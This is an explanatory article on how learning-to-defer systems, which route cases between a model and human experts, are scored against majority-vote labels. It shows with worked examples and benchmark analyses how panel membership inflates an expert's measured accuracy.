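# Scoring deferral systems against majority-vote labels: agreement with annotators and accuracy about the truth

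## How a deferral system works and how it is scored

A deferral system combines a model with a rule that sends some cases to a human expert, whose answer is final. Researchers have proposed such systems for reading chest X-rays, classifying tissue samples and moderating online content, where a model can handle many cases cheaply but people still do better on some of the rest. The field that trains these systems is called learning to defer. Its usual measure of success is test accuracy, the share of labelled test cases in which the final answer, whether from the model or the expert, matches the label.

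People often supplied those labels too. For example, three pathologists each label a small image of colon tissue as normal, serrated, adenoma or adenocarcinoma (serrated growths and adenomas can precede cancer, and adenocarcinoma is cancer). Two choose adenoma and one chooses serrated, so adenoma becomes the test answer. The model has low confidence on this image and defers to one of the two who chose adenoma, so the system scores a point. *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses this arrangement on a collection of colon images called Chaoyang, where the three pathologists match their own majority vote 91%, 88% and 99% of the time.

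Suppose the growth really was serrated. Then the pathologist who was scored as correct had misdiagnosed it, and the one who was outvoted was right. Test accuracy in a set-up like this counts agreements with a group of annotators, but readers will easily mistake it for a count of correct diagnoses. How much can the two counts differ, and does the difference make deferring to humans look better or worse than it is?

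### The model, the deferral rule and the expert

Classifiers that may decline to answer go back at least to Chow's work in 1957, as Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick (2023) recount in *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts*. In that tradition, declining a case typically carries a fixed penalty c, so the best policy is to answer only when the model is at least 1 − c confident. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added a human expert who is sometimes wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then formulated the version that later papers build on.

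The classifier h takes the features x of a case, such as the pixels of an image, and outputs one of K labels. The deferral rule r takes the same features and outputs 0 or 1. The system outputs the classifier's answer when r(x) = 0 and the expert's answer, m, when r(x) = 1. The system must apply r before the expert answers. The expert may have information that neither h nor r receives, such as a patient's history.

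Mozannar and Sontag score the whole arrangement by its system loss:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} · 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Here y is the label, 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces holds and 0 otherwise, and E takes the average over cases. Only one of the two products can be non-zero for any given case. If the model kept the case, a wrong answer from the model adds an error and the expert's opinion is irrelevant; if the case went to the expert, it is the other way round. So the loss is the error rate of the system as a whole, and one minus the loss is its accuracy. (A more general version lets errors carry other costs and can add a fee for each call on the expert.)

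The best possible rule follows from looking at one value of x at a time. If the model answers with label k, it errs with probability 1 − P(Y = k | x). It should therefore pick the most probable label, which leaves a risk of one minus the highest of these probabilities. If the case goes to the expert, the risk is 1 − P(M = Y | x), where P(M = Y | x) is the probability that the expert matches the label on cases with these features. Choosing the smaller risk means deferring exactly when

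max over k of P(Y = k | x) ≤ P(M = Y | x).

If the probabilities for the four tissue classes are 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the pathologist matches the label on 80% of such images, answering carries a 45% risk of error and deferring a 20% risk, so the system should defer. On an image where the top probability is 0.97, deferring to the same pathologist would raise the risk from 3% to 20%. With several experts, the system compares its top probability with the accuracy of the best expert for that x. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives a short proof.

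Every term here refers to the label. The model's and the expert's errors are both measured against y, and both probabilities in the optimal rule are about Y. The theory takes a list of triples (x, y, m) as given and does not cover how y was determined.

Training uses the labels in the same way. The system loss changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot minimize it directly, and researchers use a smooth surrogate loss instead. Mozannar and Sontag give the network K + 1 outputs, one for each label and one for "defer". Training on each case raises the output for y, and also raises the defer output if m = y. The network therefore learns to defer in regions of the data where the expert often matches y.

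Later work has found faults in this 2020 method. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, built data on which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors. The 2020 method and the other earlier methods they tried all failed to find a good pair. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) finds the same weakness in extensions of the method to several experts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, found that the classifier in those extensions also learns less well as the number of experts grows, to the point where adding competent experts can lower the accuracy of the whole system. Their replacement trains on only one expert per case, the most confident of those who matched the label.

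The target has changed much less than the training methods. Liu and colleagues still define the system loss as errors in the final answer, measured against y, whether the model or the expert gave it. They describe overall system accuracy as the typical measure.

A related approach, learning to complement, combines the expert's answer with the model's, whereas deferral picks one or the other. It can therefore use information that deferral discards. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), a model uses vital signs, a doctor uses the patient's spoken history, and the diagnosis requires both.

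### Coverage and the accuracy-coverage curve

Experts' time is limited, so users need to know how many cases a deferral system sends to the expert as well as how accurate the system is. Coverage is the share of cases that the model answers itself, from 0%, where the expert answers every case, to 100%, where the model does. An accuracy-coverage curve plots the system's accuracy across this range. Some systems take a target coverage, which *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) defines as the minimum share of cases that the model must answer.

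Ten invented cases are enough to draw such a curve. The system gives each case a deferral score, which is higher when deferring looks better. The table lists the cases from the highest score to the lowest, and with each row the expert takes over one more case. The reference label is the label that answers are marked against at test time.

| Case handed to the expert | Model matches reference label | Expert matches reference label | Coverage after this handover | System answers that match, out of 10 |
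|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | – | – | 1.0 | 7 |
| 1 | no | yes | 0.9 | 8 |
| 2 | no | yes | 0.8 | 9 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.7 | 9 |
| 4 | no | no | 0.6 | 9 |
| 5 | yes | yes | 0.5 | 9 |
| 6 | yes | yes | 0.4 | 9 |
| 7 | yes | no | 0.3 | 8 |
| 8 | yes | yes | 0.2 | 8 |
| 9 | yes | yes | 0.1 | 8 |
| 10 | yes | yes | 0.0 | 8 |

The model alone matches 7 of the 10 reference labels. The first two handovers correct two errors, raising the system's score to 9. The next four change nothing because the model and the expert either both match the label or both miss it. Handing over case 7 lowers the score to 8, because the model matches the label and the expert does not. The expert alone also scores 8. The measured gain is the system's accuracy minus the model's accuracy alone, which is 20 percentage points at coverage 0.8 and 10 points at coverage 0.

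The area under the curve summarizes these results in one number. The trapezoidal rule adds the eleven heights, counting the two end points at half weight, and multiplies the sum by the spacing of 0.1, which gives 0.1 × (0.35 + 7.7 + 0.40) = 0.845. A system that deferred cases at random would on average trace a straight line from 0.7 to 0.8, with an area of 0.75, so the ordering of the cases adds 0.095 to the area in this example.

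The left end of the curve is the expert's accuracy, and the right end is the model's. Anything that raises the expert's score therefore raises the left side of the curve and the area under it, even if the model and the deferral rule don't change.

Research on selective prediction also uses accuracy-coverage curves. In that setting, a model may decline a case, and no one else's answer is counted instead. Accuracy is therefore measured only on the cases the model answers, as in *ASPEST* (2023). In the ten-case example at coverage 0.8, it would be 7 out of 8, or 87.5%, compared with 90% for the deferral system.

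Mozannar and Sontag report both figures for an experiment on CIFAR-10H, a collection of small photographs with about fifty crowdworkers' labels for each. They simulated an average annotator by drawing from those labels, and this simulated expert was 95.22% accurate. Their best variant answered 51.67% of the images itself and got 99.2% of those right, while the system as a whole, including the deferred images, reached 96.29%. The expert was therefore right on only about 93% of the deferred images, presumably because the rule deferred the harder ones. A competing method, which compares separately trained estimates of the model's and the expert's confidence, answered 79.48% of the images itself and reached 95.09% overall, about the same as the expert alone.

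Researchers often draw the curve after training, much as in the table. They compute deferral scores for the whole test set, sort the cases, and defer from the top until they reach the coverage they want. Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in the published version of *Coverage-Constrained Human-AI Cooperation with Multiple Experts*, object that a working system cannot sort all the cases first, because it must decide about each one as it arrives. This objection is somewhat weaker if researchers choose the threshold on separate validation data, as Mozannar and colleagues do for their operating point in the 2023 paper.

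Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an author can choose to show the more flattering curve. The same method produced clearly different curves on the same test images when trained once with a coverage target of 0.2 and once with 0.6. Zhang and colleagues instead build the target into training and train a separate system for each of five targets. This also takes some care. In *Probabilistic Learning to Defer*, Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2025) tried to reach a coverage of 0.2 by adding a simple penalty to the training loss, but a penalty weight of 1 produced a coverage of 0 and a weight of 50 produced a coverage of 1.

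### True labels and reference labels

All the accuracies so far are measured accuracies, the share of answers that match the reference label. True accuracy is the share that match the true label, which is the correct answer to the task's question, whether or not anyone has observed it. For the colon image, the true label is the tissue's actual type, and the reference label is the type chosen by two out of three pathologists. Those three pathologists are the panel, the annotators whose votes produce the reference label. The scored expert is the pathologist to whom the model defers, who in the Chaoyang arrangement is also on the panel.

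Suppose that in the ten-case example, the panel and the scored expert made the same mistake on case 2, the model's answer was right, and every other reference label is correct. The model alone then has a true accuracy of 8 out of 10, rather than its measured 7. The system at coverage 0.8 deferred case 2 to the expert, so its true accuracy is also 8 out of 10, rather than its measured 9. One wrong label has turned a true gain of zero into a measured gain of 20 points. A wrong label can also make the measured gain too small, as when the scored expert is right and the panel is wrong.

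The theory of the optimal rule contains no safeguard against this. With the panel's label in place of Y, the rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely to match the panel as the model is. This is the best possible rule for matching the panel, but whether it is also a good rule for getting the tissue right depends on how the panel errs and on whether the expert or the model makes the same errors. The derivation also doesn't require the expert's answer and the label to be independent given x, so it still holds when the expert's own vote helped to make the label. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) makes the point about independence explicitly for the expert's probability of being correct.

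In their 2023 paper, Mozannar and colleagues stress that the label and the expert's answer are different things, even though the label "could also come from humans". In their example, three or more radiologists agree on the label for a chest X-ray, and the scored expert is a single radiologist "not involved with the label". This separation keeps experts from being scored against their own votes. The consensus can still be wrong, since radiologists looking at the same unclear film can all miss the same pneumonia.

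## Where the test labels in deferral benchmarks come from

Researchers test deferral systems on a fairly small set of public datasets. Of the nine in the table below, only two combine answers from real people with a reference label that those people did not help to make. In three others, the experts being scored sit on the panel that produced the reference label. The remaining four have no human expert, because a program produces the "expert's" answers by altering the reference label.

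In an appendix to the 2024 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues state unusually clearly where the test labels for all six of their datasets come from. They use the labels supplied with CIFAR-100, HAM10000 and Galaxy Zoo, and a majority vote for MiceBone, Chaoyang and the NIH chest X-rays. Supplied labels can also come from votes, though, as in Galaxy Zoo, where they are tallies of volunteers' answers.

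| Benchmark | Source of the reference label | Annotators per item | Expert | Expert on the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | Original CIFAR-10 label, checked by paid students | No vote for the label; about 51 crowdworkers supply expert answers | Real, drawn from the crowdworkers | No |
| ImageNet-16H | Original ImageNet category, merged into 16 groups | Varies for the label; about 6 people supply expert answers | Real | No |
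| CIFAR-100 | Original label, made as for CIFAR-10 | No vote | Simulated | No, but made from the label |
| HAM10000 | Tissue examination, follow-up, further imaging or expert consensus | Varies | Simulated | No, but made from the label |
| Galaxy Zoo | Volunteers' answers | Dozens | Simulated | No, but made from the label |
| Davidson hate-speech data | Majority vote of crowdworkers | 3 or more | Simulated by Mozannar and Sontag | No, but made from the label |
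| NIH chest X-rays | Majority vote in Zhang and colleagues, adjudicated label in Nguyen and colleagues | 3 at the first reading | Real | Yes |
| Chaoyang | Majority vote of pathologists | 3 | Real | Yes |
| MiceBone | Majority vote | Given as 1 to 5, though 8 people labelled every image | Real | Yes |

### Everyday photographs

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Their makers searched the web for the name of each class and paid students to remove the pictures that did not fit. Other researchers later asked crowdworkers to classify the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and released the answers as CIFAR-10H. In a deferral experiment, the crowdworkers serve as the expert and the original label is the reference, so no crowdworker is scored against a label they helped choose. The students and the crowdworkers can still make the same mistake, since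 a cat in a blurry picture 32 pixels wide may look like a dog to both.

The expert in these experiments is a composite of many annotators. Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *L2CU*, a method for pairing a model with users who were not in its training data, count 2,571 crowdworkers and about 51 labels per image, which comes to roughly 200 images per person. No one labelled the whole test set, so the average annotator that Mozannar and Sontag simulate is in effect a different person for each image. This composite is right on 91.0% of cats and 97.8% of horses, so a deferral rule can learn which classes the crowd finds hard, but not the habits of any one person.

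*Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans (LECOMH)* (Zhang, Wells and Carneiro, 2023) draws up to three labels per image from the same pool, because its training data, CIFAR-10N, has three per image.

ImageNet-16H has a better safeguard. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine took 1,200 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web images, sorted them into 16 broad categories, added visual noise and asked people to classify the degraded versions. The reference labels derive from those of ImageNet's own crowdworkers, who had seen the clean photographs. A panel that saw clearer images than the scored expert should rarely share the expert's mistakes. This is harder to arrange in medicine, where the panel usually has no clearer image to look at.

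For CIFAR-100, deferral researchers simulate the experts. About 10% of the test images are duplicates or near-duplicates of training images, so Zhang and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both use ciFAIR-100, a version that replaces those images with others of the same class. This prevents a model from scoring higher by memorizing training images, but it doesn't correct wrong labels on the remaining images.

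### Skin lesions, galaxies and tweets

HAM10000 contains about 10,000 magnified photographs of pigmented skin lesions in seven diagnostic classes. Its reference labels are the strongest in the table because more than half of the lesions were diagnosed from tissue examined under a microscope.

Galaxy Zoo has 60,000 images of galaxies, and hundreds of thousands of volunteers answered questions about their shapes. Zhang and colleagues follow an earlier set-up by Verma and colleagues and use the volunteers' answer to the first question as the truth. That question asked whether the galaxy is smooth or has features such as a disk. The label is therefore a crowd's opinion, although the crowd is much larger than a hospital panel. The scored experts are simulated, so unlike those on Chaoyang, they did not contribute to the label.

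The Davidson data consist of 24,783 tweets in three classes: hate speech, offensive language and neither. At least three crowdworkers judged each tweet, and the majority decided. (Whether such a tweet has a true label at all is disputed.)

Labels can also come from software. Mozannar and Sontag ran experiments on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest X-rays, for which software extracted the labels for 14 findings from radiologists' written reports. The reference label can therefore be wrong because the radiologist misread the X-ray or because the software misread the report.

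### Medical panels

The NIH data in these benchmarks are 4,374 chest X-rays that radiologists labelled for four findings. Deferral researchers mostly use only one finding, airspace opacity, because it is present in nearly half of the images. Three radiologists initially read each X-ray. Zhang and colleagues describe the test label as a majority vote, while Nguyen and colleagues describe it as adjudicated, meaning that radiologists reviewed disputed images again. The difference is odd because the two papers share three authors.

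The paper that introduced these labels has the words "radiologist-adjudicated reference standards" in its title, which supports Nguyen and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues may have computed their own majority vote from the individual readings or described the adjudicated labels loosely. Adjudication and majority voting can give different labels only on split items, where the three first readers did not all agree. Even so, the 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues is the clearest recent departure from majority voting among these benchmarks.

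The two papers also differ on who the expert is. Nguyen and colleagues report that 22 radiologists each read only some of the images, with little overlap. They defer only to the radiologist with the most readings, who covered 2,350 images. Zhang and colleagues list three experts for the whole collection. If the busiest radiologist read only 2,350 of the 4,374 images, no one read them all, so these "experts" are presumably the first, second and third readings of each image, regardless of who made them.

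Chaoyang, the collection of colon images from the first section, originally had a test set containing only images on which all three pathologists agreed, according to Zhang and colleagues in the 2023 paper. Unanimous labels are more likely to be right, so this is a sensible way to test a classifier. But it is useless for testing deferral, because each pathologist matches the reference label on every image, and handing every case to any one of them gives a perfect score.

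They therefore reshuffled all 6,160 images into 4,725 for training and 1,435 for testing. The new test set has 986 unanimous images and 449 (31%) on which one pathologist disagreed with the other two, whereas the old one had no split images. The change made deferral measurable, but it also added the images whose reference labels are least certain.

The same paper also includes an even stronger expert. For comparison with methods that can defer to only one person, the researchers sometimes use the majority vote of the available labels as that person's answer. When the majority vote is also the test label, this expert is always scored as correct.

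MiceBone consists of 7,240 microscope images of collagen fibres, cut from scans of six mice, three of which had brittle bone disease. Annotators labelled each image as showing fibres that run in similar directions, fibres that run in dissimilar directions, or nothing of interest (background or noise). Nguyen and colleagues write that one to five annotators labelled each image, but also that eight of the 79 annotators labelled the whole dataset. These statements cannot both be true of the same set of labels, and Zhang and colleagues repeat them. The eight annotators serve as the experts and the majority vote serves as the truth, but it is unclear how many votes a typical label is based on.

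### Why researchers use the votes they have

Benchmarks use majority-vote labels mainly because many images have no better label. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a definitive label in medical imaging often requires final pathology, a laboratory examination of the tissue, and many patients never have one. A doctor has no grounds to take tissue from someone whose X-ray looks normal. Restricting the test set to patients with pathology would give better labels, but it would over-represent suspicious cases.

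Deferral also needs more human answers than ordinary classification does. A deferral rule may send any test case to the expert, so the researcher must already have the expert's answer to every case. With eight experts to choose from, as on MiceBone, that means eight answers per image, or 57,920 for the whole dataset. Few public datasets have anything close to this. Nguyen and colleagues remark that the NIH radiologists labelled few of the same images, which makes it hard to form a test set for deferral. Researchers therefore look for datasets in which several people labelled the same items, and the votes that supply the experts' answers can then supply the reference label too, without further labelling.

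A separate panel would require a lot of work. Three more pathologists would have to make 4,305 new readings to label the 1,435 test images in the 2023 Chaoyang split, as many as the original three made. Research groups that develop training methods rarely have pathologists available for this.

Researchers also want to compare their results with earlier ones, which is harder if they correct the labels themselves. On Chaoyang, corrected labels would disrupt these comparisons less than one might expect, because the papers share the rule for making the label but not the test images. Zhang and colleagues test on 1,435 images in their 2023 paper and 1,627 in their 2024 paper. Nguyen and colleagues give the sizes of the original split, with 2,139 test images, but they report that one of the pathologists is right only 87% of the time, which is impossible on a test set where the pathologists agreed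 on every image. Pitawela and colleagues keep the original split but set aside 80 of its test images for validation.

There are better ways to combine labels than a plain majority vote. Zhang and colleagues use one of them, CROWDLAB, for training, but they use the majority vote for testing. CROWDLAB first trains a classifier on the majority vote. It then forms a new consensus from the annotators' labels and the classifier's predictions, giving more weight to whichever source seems more trustworthy. It also gives each consensus label a confidence score, and the researchers discard training cases that score 0.5 or less.

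A good reason to keep CROWDLAB labels out of the test set is that a classifier helps to choose them, and another classifier trained on the same images is likely to make similar mistakes. Scoring a model against these labels would favour the model, much as scoring a pathologist against a panel favours a pathologist who sits on it. A plain majority vote at least uses no classifier. But a system trained on one kind of consensus label and tested on another can lose points where the two differ, even when its answer is correct.

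### The statistical case for voting

A mathematical argument also supports majority voting, and it is strong if its assumptions hold. Suppose n annotators label a case independently, and each is right with probability p > ½. On average, np votes are correct. The majority can be wrong only if n/2 or fewer votes are correct, which is at least n(p − ½) below the average.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sums of independent quantities, limits the probability of a shortfall of size t to exp(−2t²/n). Putting in t = n(p − ½) gives

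P(majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

The bound shrinks exponentially as the number of annotators grows. With 25 annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the bound is exp(−4.5), or about 1.1%, and the exact probability is about 0.04%. The argument also covers tasks with more than two classes, because a label with more than half of the votes wins however many classes there are.

The bound is too loose to be useful for three annotators, but we can compute the exact figure. If each is independently right 90% of the time, at least two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Voting would cut the error rate from 10% to at most 2.8%, since with several classes two wrong annotators may also disagree with each other and leave no majority. If the scored expert were someone other than these annotators, also right 90% of the time, few researchers would worry about a reference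 label of that quality.

The weak point is the assumption that annotators err independently given the true label, meaning that one annotator's mistake does not change the probability that the next will make it too. Real cases differ in difficulty, which is enough to break this assumption.

Suppose 80% of the images in a test set are easy and everyone labels them correctly. The other 20% are so unclear that each annotator does no better than a coin toss between two labels. Each annotator is then right 90% of the time overall. The majority is wrong on half of the unclear images, whether the panel has three members or 301, so the reference label is wrong on 10% of the test set, as often as a single annotator's label. If annotators mislabel the unclear images more than half the time, a larger panel makes the reference label less accurate.

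The number of votes is a poor guide to the quality of a label. Galaxy Zoo has many more votes per item than Chaoyang, but if a distant galaxy's disk is too faint to show up in the image, nearly all of the volunteers will see the galaxy as smooth, and more votes will only make the wrong label look more certain. Deferral makes this worse, because a good deferral rule sends the difficult images to the expert, and the bound is least likely to hold on those images.

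### Simulated experts

Experiments on CIFAR-100, HAM10000, Galaxy Zoo and the Davidson data avoid the shortage of human answers by inventing the expert. The researcher starts from the reference label and changes it at a chosen rate. For HAM10000, Zhang and colleagues create one expert who is wrong on 5% of malignant lesions and 15% of benign ones, and another with the two rates swapped. For Galaxy Zoo they use 5% and 15% for smooth and featured galaxies. (As printed, both Galaxy Zoo experts have the same rates, so one of them is probably a slip and the researchers meant to swap those as well.)

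In such an experiment, the reference label is correct by definition and any expert label that differs from it counts as an error, so the results cannot reveal a wrong reference label.

Suppose the volunteers mislabelled 4 galaxies in 100, and a simulated expert departs from their label 10% of the time in both classes. The expert's measured accuracy is 90%, but that score counts the expert as correct when it repeats the volunteers' mistakes. It classifies a mislabelled galaxy correctly only when it departs from their label, so its true accuracy is 0.96 × 0.9 + 0.04 × 0.1, or 86.8%. A real astronomer might have recognized all four. Simulating experts this way excludes anyone who knows better than the volunteers, and that knowledge is a large part of the reason to defer to a human.

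One advantage of simulated experts is that the researcher knows exactly where they fail and can therefore check whether a deferral rule has found the right cases. They are also cheap enough to allow experiments that nobody could run with people. In the published version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues add 47 synthetic experts to the three they began with on CIFAR-100 and find that performance improves markedly from two experts to three and then soon levels off.

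That result follows from how the experts were built. CIFAR-100's classes fall into 20 groups, and each expert is always right on six or seven of these groups and wrong half the time on the rest. Together, the first three experts cover all 20 groups, though real specialists rarely divide a field so neatly. With these experts, a rule that learned who is reliable on which group could reach 100% measured accuracy without help from the model, although each expert alone is right only about two thirds of the time.

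The design may also exaggerate the advantage of methods that are good at choosing between experts. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' method beats the next best by 7.7 points of area under the accuracy-coverage curve (88.88 against 81.17). On their six other test set-ups, which include real panels and milder simulations, the lead is between 0.9 and 2.8 points. The method comes first in every set-up, so the simulation did not create its advantage, but the size of the lead on CIFAR-100 probably reflects the invented experts more than the gain a hospital could expect. The phrase "real-world dataset" can also mislead, because the published version applies it to HAM10000 and Galaxy Zoo, where the images are real but the experts are simulated.

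The assumptions in a simulation can also determine the answer to a fairness question, and this can go unnoticed. On the Davidson data, Mozannar and Sontag simulate experts whose error rates can depend on whether a language model judges a tweet to be in African-American English. One of these experts, whom they call fair, labels tweets from both groups correctly with probability 0.9. They then compare how often harmless tweets from each group are flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap between the groups is 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for the fair expert, and 0.449 when an older deferral method combines the two.

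This shows that a system can be less fair than either of its parts, and the control that simulation gives made the problem easy to find. But whether a tweet counts as harmless depends on the crowdworkers' labels. If the crowdworkers were too quick to call African-American English offensive, the fair expert would usually repeat their judgement, and the measured gap would not reflect that bias.

Pitawela and colleagues try to simulate users more realistically by modelling each one on an actual annotator. For each pair of classes, they compute how often the annotator chose label n when the consensus label was c. These rates form a table with one row for each consensus label. To simulate the annotator on a test image labelled c, they draw an answer at random using the rates in row c. The simulated user therefore tends to make the same mistakes as the annotator, such as taking horses for deer.

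The simulation loses the link between mistakes and particular images. If a pathologist called 10% of the consensus adenomas serrated, the simulated pathologist will miscall a random 10% of the test adenomas, including textbook examples. The real pathologist would mostly have miscalled ambiguous ones. Since the model also tends to fail on ambiguous images, the simulation makes human and machine errors coincide less often than they really do, which makes cooperation between the two look easier. The table also records any mistake the annotator shared with the consensus as a correct answer.

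Pitawela and colleagues test on images from Chaoyang's original test set, where all three pathologists had agreed, according to Zhang and colleagues (2023). They report that their method raised the average accuracy of two simulated pathologists from 85.8% to 98.8%. But the real pathologists had matched the reference label on all of these images, so the method was correcting mistakes that none of them had made. Pitawela and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated test sets for Chaoyang and for Fashion-MNIST-H, a collection of clothing images, "might not completely mimic real annotator inputs".

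## When the scored expert's own vote is part of the reference label

Suppose three people sort X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" by tossing coins, and the majority of their answers becomes the reference label. Each of them will match that label 75% of the time, because the majority goes against one person's answer only if both of the others land on the opposite answer, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. In a group of five, at least three of the other four must land on the opposite answer. That happens 5 times in 16, so each person scores 69%.

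A model that also tosses a coin scores 50% against the same labels, because it has no vote. Deferring all of its cases to one of the three people raises measured accuracy by 25 points but leaves true accuracy unchanged.

### How much a vote is worth

Real annotators know more than a coin does. Let each of the three be right with probability p on a two-label task, and let them err independently. An annotator misses the majority label either by being right while both of the others are wrong, or by being wrong while both of the others are right. The two probabilities add up to

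p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p),

so the annotator's measured accuracy is 1 − p(1 − p). An annotator with a true accuracy of 0.80 scores 0.84. In general the score exceeds the true accuracy by (1 − p)².

A person or model outside the panel scores lower than an equally accurate panel member. With p = 0.8, the majority label is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. An outsider who is also right 80% of the time, and errs independently of the panel, matches the label when both are right or both are wrong. The probability of a match is 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 0.74. The outsider's score is therefore about 6 points below their true accuracy, while the panel member's is 4 points above.

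The 10-point gap comes entirely from the cases where the other two panel members disagree with each other. These make up 2p(1 − p) of the total, or 32%. On every one of them the annotator's own vote becomes the reference label, so the annotator cannot miss. The outsider agrees with that vote only 68% of the time and loses the remaining 32% of the 32%. The same reasoning works for larger panels with an odd number of members:

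advantage over an equally accurate outsider = 2p(1 − p) × P(the other members split evenly).

With five members and p = 0.8, the other four split evenly on about 15% of cases, and the advantage falls to 4.9 points.

To match the measured accuracy of 0.84 for a panel member who is right 80% of the time, a model needs a true accuracy of about 0.93. This is because a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of 0.896a + 0.104(1 − a). A model that is right 90% of the time scores 0.82. If the system deferred every case from that model to the panel member, its measured accuracy would rise by 2 points while its true accuracy fell by 10 points.

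The next table gives the same calculation for other levels of accuracy, always with a panel of three.

| True accuracy of each annotator | Measured accuracy of a panel member | Measured accuracy of an equally accurate outsider | True accuracy an outsider needs for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 76.0% | 53.0% | out of reach |
| 70% | 79.0% | 61.4% | out of reach |
| 80% | 84.0% | 73.8% | 92.9% |
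| 90% | 91.0% | 87.8% | 93.4% |
| 95% | 95.3% | 94.3% | 95.9% |

In the first two rows, even an outsider who is always right scores below a panel member, because the majority is wrong so often. This happens whenever p is below 1/√2, or about 71%.

The problem is negligible for good annotators, as in the last row, only if their mistakes fall evenly over the cases, which they rarely do. In the test set from the previous section, everyone labels 80% of the images correctly and tosses a coin on the other 20%, so each annotator has a true accuracy of 90%. Against the majority of three, each scores 100% on the easy images and 75% on the unclear ones, or 95% overall. A model with the same strengths and weaknesses scores 90%. If the system defers exactly the unclear images, its measured accuracy rises to 95%, but its true accuracy stays at 90%.

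A well-trained deferral rule will send the unclear images to the expert, even though the expert is guessing on them. On those images the expert matches the label 75% of the time, and the model matches it 50% of the time.

These figures assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. A model trained on the panel's votes may learn some of the panel's habitual mistakes, which would raise its measured accuracy and narrow the gap.

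### The 99% pathologist

On Chaoyang, the collection of colon images with three pathologists and four tissue classes, Nguyen and colleagues report that the pathologists are 91%, 87% and 99% accurate "according to this majority vote". Zhang and colleagues report 88% for the second pathologist.

We can check such figures by counting errors image by image. Images on which all three pathologists agree add no errors, and each image on which two agree against the third adds exactly one, for the pathologist in the minority. If no image received three different labels, the three measured error rates must therefore add up to the share of images that were split. Here they add up to 9 + 13 + 1 = 23%, or 22% with the other figure for the second pathologist.

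Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Complement with Multiple Humans*, count 862 split images in their training set, which with the 449 in their test set makes 1,311 of 6,160, or 21.3%. Rounding explains the difference from 22%, and just fails to explain the difference from 23%. (Their counts leave out one training image, which may have received three different labels.)

The check also shows that the reported accuracies describe the dataset as a whole, since they fit neither of its original halves. The error rates would add up to zero on the test half, where the annotators were unanimous, and to about 33% on the training half.

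The average measured accuracy of the three pathologists is one minus a third of the share of split items, or about 93%. This figure doesn't depend on what the tissue really was, so it would be the same if the outvoted pathologist had been right every time. With three annotators and no three-way splits, the average cannot fall below 67%.

The third pathologist's 99% score means that the other two jointly outvoted the third on about 1% of the images, or roughly 60. The first two disagreed on about 21% of the images (9% + 12%), and on all of these the third pathologist's vote settled the reference label. The third pathologist could be marked wrong only on the remaining 79%, where the first two agreed, and those were presumably the easier images.

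The figure still carries some information, because all three pathologists had a vote and the third was in the minority far less often than the others. If the three erred independently, only a nearly flawless reader would be outvoted so rarely. But a reader of ordinary skill would score just as well by seeing the other two labels first and settling any disagreement, or by sharing some labeling habits with the first pathologist and others with the second. Even if every unanimous label is correct, the votes are compatible with any true accuracy from 78% to 100% for each of the three pathologists.

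Nguyen and colleagues report that the radiologist they defer to on the NIH chest X-rays is also 99% accurate against the adjudicated label. When the three initial readers of an X-ray disagreed, they reviewed it again for up to five rounds, and could see everyone's earlier labels and notes. The scored radiologist was presumably one of the three for each image, and so helped determine the label. If the recorded answers come from the last round, a 99% match is nearly automatic. The three readings that Zhang and colleagues score on the same collection match the reference only 89%, 94% and 80% of the time.

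Anyone with the individual readings could also use those last three figures to check whether Zhang and colleagues used a majority vote on the X-rays, which the previous section left open. The task has two labels, so three-way splits are impossible. If every image has exactly three readings and the label is their majority, the readers must have disagreed on 11 + 6 + 20 = 37% of the images.

### Where the systems send their cases

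A deferral system with several experts learns which of them matches the label most often. On Chaoyang, Nguyen and colleagues trained a system to leave about a quarter of the cases to the model, and it could divide the rest among the pathologists in any proportion. It sent 46% of all test cases to the third pathologist, 17% to the first and 12% to the second. Its measured accuracy was 97.4%, compared with about 82% for the model alone.

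When the researchers made the system share the work evenly among the three pathologists, measured accuracy fell only to 96.4%. They recommend even sharing because a one-point gain is too small to justify overloading the best pathologist, who might tire and make more mistakes. Self-inclusion is another reason to discount that gain, because the favoured pathologist's vote settled most of the disputes.

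On Chaoyang, Zhang and colleagues' method had an area under the accuracy-coverage curve of 88.9 with all three pathologists available and 84.8 without the third. They attribute the difference to the method picking out the most accurate pathologist when it can. Their results for other methods support this explanation. Verma and colleagues' method, which also chooses between specific experts, gained 4.9 points from adding the third pathologist. Three methods that work with a single expert, simulated by drawing one of the available pathologists at random for each image, gained only 1.2 to 2.2 points.

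The experiment with two pathologists removes the dominant expert from the pool but not from the test label, which is still the majority vote of all three. When the two remaining pathologists agree, they form the majority and both are marked correct. When they disagree, the third pathologist's vote is the label (again leaving aside three-way splits), so choosing well between the two means predicting which of them the third agreed with.

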